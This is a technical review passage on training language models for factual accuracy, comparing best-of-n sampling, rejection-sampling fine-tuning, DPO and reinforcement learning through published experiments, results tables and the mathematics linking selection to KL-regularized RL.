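FactTune had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies than Llama-2-chat, a general chat model of the same size, and a 40% lower rate in medical answers. Llama-2-chat is a fairly easy comparison because its developers had many other goals, so an SFT model trained for the same two tasks is a more informative baseline. The version of FactTune that used Wikipedia was the only method in the study that produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than this SFT model in both domains. The evaluation used the same kind of automated check as the training,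 so some of the gain could come from learning what the checker accepts.

DPO treats each answer as a unit. If the better of two biographies has six true claims and two false ones, training can make the false ones more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores individual sentences and trains the model only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

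### Training on facts the model does not know

If factual answers make good training examples, then answers from a more factual system should make better ones. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biographies with Llama-2 7B. It compared training the model on biographies it wrote unaided with training it on more accurate ones it wrote using passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

| System | Factual precision | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography |
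|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval (the teacher) | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies, unselected | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on the teacher's biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by factuality | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with the teacher's biographies preferred to the model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

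The teacher was far more accurate than the base model, but training on the teacher's biographies made the model worse, and much worse with DPO. Using DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by factuality, helped, but only by 2.5 percentage points over the base model. The pilot doesn't include a model trained simply to imitate its own most factual biographies, so it doesn't directly test rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

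Lin and colleagues think the teacher's biographies contained facts that the base model had not learned. Training a model to state such facts may teach it a general habit of giving details whether or not it has any basis for them. The counts fit this explanation. The teacher wrote 34.5 facts per biography and the base model 36.4, but the model trained with DPO to prefer the teacher's biographies wrote 47.6, and all of the increase was in false ones. However, the pilot doesn't measure which facts the model knew, and the model may also have learned from differences in style between the two sets of biographies.

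In a larger experiment, Llama-2 70B also had higher precision on biographies when fine-tuned on its own answers (48.5%) than on answers written by people (44.7%). But fine-tuning on its own answers made it slightly worse at following instructions. FLAME, the full method, therefore uses human answers for requests such as stories and the model's own answers for factual questions. It then applies DPO with two sets of pairs, one ranked by how well the answers follow instructions and the other by factuality.

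FLAME reached a factual precision of 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for the same two stages of training without the factuality measures, and it followed instructions about equally well. However, the base model scored 53.1% when prompted with a few example biographies. FLAME therefore reduced the loss of factual precision during training, but did not make the model more factual than it was before.

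### Selecting existing examples by score

Scores can also be used to select training examples that the model didn't generate. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) did this for machine translation in *There's no Data Like Better Data*. Their scorers estimate a translation's quality by looking at it alongside the source sentence, without a human translation to compare it with. They scored tens of millions of sentence pairs, kept the higher-scoring half and trained new translation models on it.

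On an English-to-German test from 2023, a model trained on all the data scored 81.8 points on COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality. Training on a random half of the data gave 80.8, and using a filter designed to catch mismatched sentences gave 82.2. Selecting data with the better of the two quality scorers gave 83.5. Its gain over using all the data was larger for some other language pairs, up to 2.8 points, but there was often no gain on technical talks.

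The scorer behind the 83.5 was not very accurate on individual sentences. Its scores correlated at only 0.38 with human ratings of English-to-German translations, so a filter using it would often withhold a good translation or let a bad one through. Scoring errors matter less when selecting training data, because the chosen half only has to be better on average.

These sentence pairs came from outside the model, as did the biographies that harmed Llama-2 in the FLAME pilot. The results may differ because the source sentence contains most of what a translation model needs, whereas a model writing a biography without retrieval relies on what it learned earlier. Peter and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, so the models had no existing knowledge that the selected data could conflict with.

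### Fine-tuning and best-of-n on bit strings

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with best-of-n mathematically. The task is to continue a string of zeros and ones correctly. The SFT learner is given n correct continuations and picks, from a fixed set of rules, the one that best predicts each next bit. The best-of-n learner gets n continuations from a base model, each marked right or wrong, and trains its scorer on them. Best-of-n also requires the base model to have a minimum chance of producing a correct continuation for every prompt.

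SFT has the advantage over best-of-n if one of the available rules is exactly correct and every training example follows it. The number of examples SFT needs then grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length. For best-of-n, the number can grow in proportion to the length if the marks depend only on the last bit, because the scorer has to learn the outcome of a long chain of steps. Most of this disadvantage disappears when the marks cover the whole string.

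Best-of-n has the advantage when none of the rules is exactly correct. SFT can then fail completely, even with unlimited data and even if one of the rules always gets the last bit right. This happens because SFT trains the model to predict each bit from correct earlier bits, but in use the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its scorer learns from continuations that the base model produced. How well it does depends on how accurate a scorer the learner can find.

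In the third case, one of the rules is correct, but the training examples allow more than one acceptable continuation. Both methods succeed with enough examples, but SFT can need more of them as answers get longer, while best-of-n does not.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that SFT should become more competitive as models become more expressive, especially on tasks with long answers. Their results don't apply directly to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because their SFT examples come from an ideal source rather than from the model's own selected answers. The third case is probably the closest match to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because a filter that checks only final answers will keep several different solutions to the same problem, including some that reach the right answer through odd reasoning.

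### Wasted samples, lost variety and stale data

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards most of the answers the developer generates. In the three-answer example, imitating A makes the other two answers less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1, and the training contains no information about whether B is worse than "I don't know". BoNBoN's results suggest this information is useful, at least in dialogue and summarization.

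Learning from bad answers may matter less in reasoning tasks. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* found that RAFT, which learns only from positively rewarded answers, was competitive with PPO and GRPO, two widely used RL algorithms that also learn from bad answers. GRPO's main advantage came from skipping prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong. Several differences could explain why RAFT did well while plain imitation gave weak results in BoNBoN. Correct and incorrect solutions differ more sharply than good and mediocre summaries, and RAFT draws new samples during training, whereas Gui and colleagues used a fixed set.

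A second objection is that imitating only the best answers narrows what the model can produce. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers with probability 0.5 each, and the scorer rates one 0.81 and the other 0.80. After one round of perfectly imitating best-of-4 outputs, the second answer has a probability of 6%, and after two rounds 0.002%, so a meaningless score difference of 0.01 has almost eliminated a good answer. Further rounds also become less useful, because the four samples are nearly identical and selecting among them changes little.

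Developers can limit the loss of variety by keeping every answer that scores above a cut-off instead of only the top one. With a cut-off of 0.75, both answers stay in the training data in their original proportion, however many rounds follow. However, the model stops improving once all its answers pass. Some of the loss is also intended, since a model that no longer gives wrong answers is less varied.

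The kept answers also go out of date. They come from the model as it was before training, so they can't correct mistakes the model starts to make later, and they can't be better than the best answers the old model happened to produce. Developers can address this by drawing new samples from the updated model. In Sessa and colleagues' summarization test, scores stopped rising early when the model learned from a fixed starting point, and soonest for the smallest n. When the starting point moved along with the model, scores kept rising even with two draws per prompt. If a developer draws new answers for every training step, the main remaining difference from RL is that RL also learns from the low-scoring answers.

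## The case for reinforcement learning on the score

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its best answers and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning trains on all of them, and the updated model writes the answers for the next step, so the scorer can penalize mistakes that emerge during training.

### One training step

The usual objective is to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

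where E[r(y)] is the average score of the answers y that the policy π gives and π₀ is the base model. This is Liu and colleagues' objective, with β in place of τ.

Scores often come from a web search or another language model, so the algorithm can't calculate how a small change in the wording would change the score. Policy-gradient methods need only the score itself. Leaving out the penalty, they move the model's parameters in the direction

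E[(r(y) − b) · ∇ ln π(y)].

Here ∇ ln π(y) is the direction that raises the probability of answer y fastest, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score for that prompt. The difference r(y) − b is the answer's advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes individual steps less erratic without changing their average direction. Without it, positive scores would make every sampled answer more likely, and it would take many samples to favor the good ones.

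In the three-answer example, the average score is 0.64. The last column below shows the effect of one step if the model has a single adjustable number for each answer and the step size is 5.

| Answer | Probability | Score | Advantage | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.16 | 0.38 |
| B: wrong but plausible | 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| C: "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.17 |

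The average score rises to 0.66. B's advantage is now −0.06 instead of −0.04, so the next step penalizes B more heavily. The step also lowers C's probability by a larger proportion than B's, whereas imitating A would have left the ratio between the two unchanged. RL therefore learns the scorer's mistake of ranking B above C.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score of an unfinished answer, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With a limit of 20%, raising a token's probability in a good answer no longer improves the training objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. In a bad answer, lowering a token's probability no longer improves the objective once the token is 0.8 times as likely.

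Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit but drops the critic, which is typically as large as the model itself (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*). It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. If four draws give A, B, B and C, their advantages are +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. If all four get the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because of the division, scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a trivial difference can have as much influence as a large one. Some versions leave out the division.

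### When a model learns to decline

Suppose the developer raises the score of "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.7. The average becomes 0.68, and the advantages change to +0.12 for A, −0.08 for B and +0.02 for C. Declining (C) now gains probability, and the wrong answer (B) loses it twice as fast as before.

Training makes C more likely only while the average score is below 0.7. On this question the model can find the correct answer, so the average soon passes 0.7, and training then shifts probability from declining to A. On a question where the model only ever produces B or C, the average can't pass 0.7, and training pushes the model towards always declining. With the original score of 0.5, training would have pushed it towards always giving the wrong answer. Training on the same scores can therefore produce a model that answers some questions and declines others, provided that it can tell the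 two kinds of question apart.

A simpler scoring scheme gives a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal s. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering, so it does better to refuse when p is less than s. Many systems that train on questions with known solutions set s to 0, so a guess never scores worse than a refusal. If s is 0.5, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

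### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

For long answers, the obvious reward is factual precision, which a model can raise by writing less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combine three terms to prevent this. With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

R = S / (T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + S) + μ · J,

where J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

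The 1 in the first denominator penalizes very short answers. One true claim scores 0.5, and ten true claims score 0.91. The Curie biography, with six supported facts out of eight, scores 0.67. Deleting its two false facts raises this to 0.86, while deleting everything except the birthplace lowers it to 0.5. The second term rewards further detail at a declining rate. The third is needed because a model can be accurate and detailed about the wrong thing. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. The answer described him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

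Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 synthetic prompts, which another model wrote to resemble real user questions and factual test questions. They first drew ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest precision. They then trained it on the other 4,000 prompts with either DPO or GRPO. A faster version of VeriScore scored answers during training, and the original graded the results on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often users would prefer the trained model's answer to the base model's.

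| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| SFT on the best of ten | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then RL on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then RL on precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then RL on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
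| SFT, then RL on all three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Adding the detail term to precision raised both factuality measures but made the answers worse, because the model padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. Adding the relevance term fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so the headline result doesn't use the detail term. When they multiplied the detail term's weight by ten in the full reward, the model wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer, and the win rate fell to 45.7%.

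The main model wrote 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 22.1 for the base model. No human checked these results. The training score and the final grade both came from versions of VeriScore, although different language models ran them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn the checker's quirks.

### Losing the whole reward for one false claim

Chen, Asai and colleagues instead simplified the reward. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any.

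The two designs differ greatly in how strongly they reward leaving out doubtful claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims that are each 99% likely to be true and five that are each 80% likely. If the claims are independent, the whole answer has only a 30% chance of being true. Dropping the five doubtful claims raises this to 90%, which triples the expected all-or-nothing reward. Expected precision rises only from 93% to 99%, and S / (T + 1) from 0.87 to 0.90.

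The all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, is also more lenient than VeriScore toward claims without clear evidence. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, while Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, so the model doesn't lose reward for a true claim too obscure to appear in the documents.

This reward doesn't favour saying more, since an additional claim can only lower the chance of a perfect answer. "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so s in the terms used above is 1 and guessing can never earn more than declining. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the model informative. In the three-answer example, A and C would both earn 1 and B would earn 0. A policy that drops B and keeps A and C in their old proportion diverges from the base model by 0.69 nats. One that always declines earns the same reward but diverges by 1.61 nats, so the penalty favours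 the first policy.

That works when the rewards are tied, but the penalty is small. With the β of 0.001 that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their larger model, the penalty for 1.61 nats is 0.0016. When a model is 90% sure of an answer, declining raises its expected reward by 0.1, which far outweighs the penalty. Training on this reward for long enough could therefore teach a model to decline anything it isn't certain of. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which probably helped. When they compared penalty strengths, a β of 0.001 produced very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. The right setting seems to depend on the model, since they used 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B.

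The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and the researchers kept those that called for checkable facts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Qwen3-32B compared every answer with passages from web pages saved in advance. For comparison, the researchers also trained on VeriScore in three ways: by imitating the most factual of eight answers, by DPO on pairs with a large gap in factuality, and by RL. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

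| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on VeriScore's top choice | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL on Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge general helpfulness. RL on VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Rewarding precision alone similarly lowered the win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment. The VeriScore baseline, as Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, has no relevance judge, so the table doesn't show whether Binary RAR is better than the three-part reward. They also tried rewarding a general judgment of quality, and the share of unsupported claims rose to 65.4%.

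On biographies, training with Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model did roughly what an excellent claim filter does, but without needing a scorer when generating text.

On short questions, it learned to do the work of a threshold filter. The test prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure, which the untrained model seldom did. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. The reported rates work out as follows:

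| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA, after training | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA, before training | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA, after training | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On PopQA the model gave 44 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer correct ones. The trade-off was worse on GPQA, with 22 fewer wrong answers and about 5 fewer correct ones, perhaps because a model has more trouble judging its own reasoning than its memory of a fact. Training doesn't seem to have erased knowledge, since accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before when the prompt required a guess.

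### A checklist of what the model already knows

Both of these rewards need documents to check answers against. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the searching before RL begins:

1. They draw eight answers to each training prompt from the base model and split them into claims.
2. A language model checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia.
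3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that prompt, with about 11 items on average.
4. Supported and refuted claims together serve as examples for a small truthfulness model, which learns to rate a claim without looking anything up.

During RL, another model compares each new answer with the checklist. If an answer agrees with six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision is 6/7. The truthfulness model rates all the claims in the answer, including those the checklist doesn't cover. In the best-performing version, checklist recall and precision each have a weight of 1/4, and the average truthfulness rating has a weight of 1/2. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct format and penalize excessive length.

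The base model itself produced every item on the checklist at least once. This avoids training the model to state facts it doesn't know, which Lin and colleagues suspected was the problem when they trained Llama-2 on biographies written with retrieval. For the same reason, the model can't learn new facts this way, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The main experiments used about 13,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-14B, a pretrained model without chat training. LongWiki is a set of questions that call for long answers based on Wikipedia articles.

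| Training | FActScore on biographies | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall at 32 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ten examples in the prompt | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| RL on FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% |
| RL on the checklist alone | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| RL on the truthfulness model alone | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| RL on both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave by far the highest precision but cut recall almost in half. Rewarding the checklist alone led the model to cover more but make slightly more errors. Using both rewards raised precision by 12 points without reducing recall, while RL on FActScore raised precision by 4 points and lowered recall by 13. The 7B and 32B models also improved.

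An untuned model is easy to improve, and the gains were smaller for the chat version of the 14B model. Its FActScore rose from 61.1% to 65.0%. On LongFact, another set of open-ended questions, its precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, but its recall at 64 claims rose from 41% to 69%. Training mostly made this model's answers longer, with about the same accuracy.

Li and colleagues list RL settings with the KL penalty turned off. Rewards for general quality and reasonable length keep the answers readable instead, so the penalty is evidently one of several ways to do this.

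### RL compared with imitation and DPO on the same scores

All three papers also compare RL with simpler training on similar scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues found the largest difference. With VeriScore as the scorer throughout, imitation (SFT) reduced the share of unsupported claims in long answers by 1.0 percentage point, DPO by 8.5 and RL by 21.3. They attribute the gap to stale data, because SFT and DPO learn from answers that the original model wrote, and even the preferred answers contain errors. They didn't try SFT or DPO with Binary RAR because the answers to many prompts all scored zero or all scored one, leaving little to choose between.

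In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, the main RL model and the DPO model were almost equally precise, at 68.1% and 67.8%, but the RL model's win rate was 16.6 points higher. Most of the difference in win rate came from the reward, because DPO ranked its pairs by precision alone. When precision was also the only reward for RL, RL beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision, four supported claims per answer and 5.7 points of win rate. DPO did much better here than in Chen, Asai and colleagues' test. The reason is unclear, although the two teams used different models and prompts.

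Li and colleagues used their checklist and truthfulness scores to train a version of the 14B model that had been distilled to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. On LongFact, DPO and RL reached almost the same precision, 77.9% and 78.3%, but recall was 43% with DPO and 67% with RL. The RL run also used the additional rewards for quality and length, so the algorithm may not account for all of the improvement.

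RL outperformed DPO in all three papers, but its precision was much higher in only one. Its main advantage was a higher win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment and a larger number of supported facts in Li and colleagues'.

A fourth paper, *Only Say What You Know*, suggests that a model can learn without RL to leave out doubtful claims. It describes calibration-aware generation, a method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers check each reasoning step with VeriScore and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new. The model then learns by ordinary supervised training to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer. Smaller models get a second round of training, in which they write their own answers and learn to match a larger trained model's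 token probabilities.

The labels affect what the model writes. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the final answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

The paper uses RL on VeriScore and RL on Binary RAR as baselines. Averaged over five sets of questions, the results were:

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
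| RL on VeriScore | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| RL on Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| Calibration-aware, first round | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Calibration-aware, both rounds | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| RL on VeriScore | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
| RL on Binary RAR | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1% |
| Calibration-aware, first round | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8% |

Calibration-aware training raised precision by 7 to 11 points. The RL baselines barely changed precision, though on Llama they raised F1 by adding supported claims. The Qwen3-8B results are hard to reconcile with Chen, Asai and colleagues' figures for the same model. In their biography test, Binary RAR reduced unsupported claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, but in this comparison precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two papers used different checkers and training runs, and researchers often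 tune a competitor's method less than their own. The table is good evidence that supervised training can work, but weaker evidence that RL doesn't work.

### What a trained model offers over a filter

Like fine-tuning on selected outputs, RL produces a model that needs only one sample per answer and doesn't need the scorer after training. Its advocates can also point to things that selecting or cutting finished answers can't do.

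A trained model can leave out claims as it writes, whereas a claim filter works on a finished text and may delete a sentence that later ones depend on. Chen, Asai and colleagues observed that their model's long answers included open acknowledgements of uncertainty about particular people or facts. A filter that only deletes text can't add such remarks to tell the reader that something is missing.

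RL can also teach a model to put into one answer the claims it would otherwise spread over several drafts. Best-of-8 sampling returns one of eight answers, including whatever gaps that answer has. Li and colleagues' checklist draws on the supported claims from all eight, so the reward is higher for an answer that covers more than any single draft did.

The third argument is that a model trained with reinforcement learning can decline to answer without a cut-off. A threshold filter needs one, and scores from different prompts may not be comparable. GRPO avoids much of that problem during training because it only compares answers to the same prompt. However, the developer loses a setting that would be easy to adjust. A hospital that wants the model to decline more often can quickly raise a filter's cut-off, but it would have to retrain this model or try a stricter prompt, which may not be enough.

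The main argument against reinforcement learning is that a trained model has to rely on its own estimate of whether an answer is correct. During training, the checker could consult documents about each question, but the model has no such documents when a user asks a new one. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B still answered 27% of PopQA questions incorrectly, and a filter with a search engine might have caught many of those errors.

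None of the four papers tests this in its main comparisons by using the training scorer to filter the base model's test answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues compare training methods, with no best-of-n or filter arm. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use VeriScore to pick the best of ten answers, but only to create training data. Li and colleagues include one training-free method, in which the model drafts an answer and then checks it by questioning itself, but this method doesn't use their scorer.

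*Only Say What You Know* comes closest, because its training answers are filtered text. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, rewriting the answers to rely on steps that had passed VeriScore's check raised their average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, before any training on them. VeriScore was used both to guide the rewriting and to grade the result, and the paper doesn't report how the trained model answers those prompts.

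## Whether selection and training produce the same outputs

If best-of-n sampling and RL gave users the same answers, a developer could choose between them on cost alone. Comparing them mathematically requires assuming that RL training finds the best policy its objective allows.

### The ideal result of RL

The policy that maximizes the RL objective, J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), turns out to be

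π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective. For any policy π, this gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove the result in much the same way in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) and note that a version appeared in 2022. Mathematicians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

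In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Answer | Base probability | Score | exp(score / β) | Product | Ideal RL | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 894 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| B: wrong but plausible | 0.5 | 0.6 | 403 | 202 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| C: "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 148 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 1,126, gives the ideal RL probabilities. Ideal RL moves 0.54 nats from the base model and best-of-4 moves 0.52. The two distributions are only 0.03 nats apart, and the largest relative difference is in C.

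### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Best-of-n has no β, so for a given model and scorer the number of draws determines how far it moves. The distance is easy to calculate if ties never happen. Let u be an answer's percentile, meaning the share of the base model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n makes an answer at percentile u more likely by a factor of n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

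KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n.

| n | Value of the formula | Actual KL in the three-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.20 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.20 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which older papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. A real model can draw the same answer twice, and the second copy gives the scorer no new option. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence cannot exceed 1.20 nats, its value for a policy that always gives A, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

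The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is correct to within 0.0005 nats for n = 16. It is therefore accurate for long answers, which the model rarely repeats word for word, and unreliable for short factual ones. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's value was well above the true value by about 20 draws. Published comparisons that use the formula overstate how far best-of-n moved from the original model, making it look less efficient than it is.

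### Ranks and score gaps

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas ideal RL also uses the size of the gaps between them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 under the base model and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.02 nats from the base model, returns the top answer 34% of the time and has an average score of 0.37. At the same KL divergence, ideal RL returns the top answer 56% of the time and averages 0.49. Best-of-8 does worse because much of its divergence comes from replacing the worst answer with the middle one, which scores only slightly higher.

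Gui and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict because they measure success differently. They argue that when scores come from preference judgments, only their order is meaningful, so the right measure is the win rate, which is how often the new policy's answer scores higher than one from the base model. If no scores tie, best-of-n wins with probability n / (n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and n of them belong to best-of-n.

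The policy with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence is also an exponential tilt, with the percentile u in place of the score. It multiplies each answer's probability by a constant times exp(c · u), where c depends on the KL divergence allowed. At the same KL divergence as best-of-2, this policy wins 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4, it wins 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. The difference is always less than one percentage point and shrinks as n grows. Best-of-n is therefore almost the same as ideal RL on percentiles, but can be quite different from ideal RL on the scores themselves.

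Beirami and colleagues also analyse a less efficient selection rule, "rewind-and-repeat", which draws answers until one reaches a cut-off. Without ties, it wins only 74% of the time at the KL divergence of best-of-4. But it needs 1.9 draws on average instead of four, so it improves more per draw.

The choice between ranks and gaps disappears if the scorer only marks answers right (1) or wrong (0). For any single question, every n then has a matching β that gives exactly the same distribution. But developers normally use one n or one β for all questions, and the match doesn't carry over from one question to another:

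| Base model's chance of being right | Best-of-4 | Ideal RL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 76% | 76% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 97% |

Ideal RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, here 7.4. Best-of-4 multiplies them by about 4 on the hardest question and by more than 150 on the easiest.

### Equivalence for long answers

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and ideal RL become equivalent as answers get longer, under the simplifying assumptions that the model draws each token independently and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. If RL may move δ nats per token from the original model and the answer has m tokens, best-of-n needs exp(m · δ) draws. The KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, then goes to zero as m grows.

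The proof relies on the identity behind the ideal RL solution, which implies that a policy within the same KL limit and with almost the same average score as π* must also be close to π* in KL divergence. Yang and colleagues therefore only need to show that best-of-n reaches nearly the same average score.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, remove the least realistic assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. The score is a sum over neighbouring stretches of text, and the equivalence still holds. They also show when the two methods agree exactly on a single output with a continuous range of scores. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to u^(n−1), where u is the percentile of its score, and ideal RL multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(r / β), where r is the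 score itself. These match only if the percentile rises exponentially with the score up to some maximum, so that answers are common near the top score and increasingly rare below it. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a real scorer.

The number of draws required is a more serious obstacle to applying the equivalence result. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, RL moves 0.11 nats per token, so best-of-n needs three draws for a ten-token answer. At the same rate, it would need about 60,000 draws for a 100-token answer and about 10^48 for a 1,000-token answer. The result also concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence between whole answers can keep growing with length, as long as it grows more slowly than the length.

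Numerical tests are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues generated random distributions and scores for more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the two methods stayed within 0.01 nats of each other for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the difference could be much larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

### Using soft best-of-n to approximate ideal RL

Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probability proportional to exp(r / λ), comes closer to ideal RL without any assumptions about tokens. As n grows with λ fixed, its outputs approach the distribution that ideal RL would reach with β = λ. Ordinary best-of-n instead approaches a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

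The paper on soft best-of-n proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence is at most sinh²(1 / (2λ)) / n. With λ = 0.5, 14 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 55,000 draws, because the target policy concentrates heavily on high-scoring answers, which may be very rare. A more precise bound uses the actual distribution. In the three-answer example with λ = 0.1, it gives 0.26 nats for four draws, 0.07 for 16 and 0.01 for 100.

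A developer could therefore get close to the outputs of ideal RL without training a model, as long as high-scoring answers are reasonably common. The developer could also use this approach to preview what a given β might do, with little compute, before starting an RL run.

### What the theorems leave out

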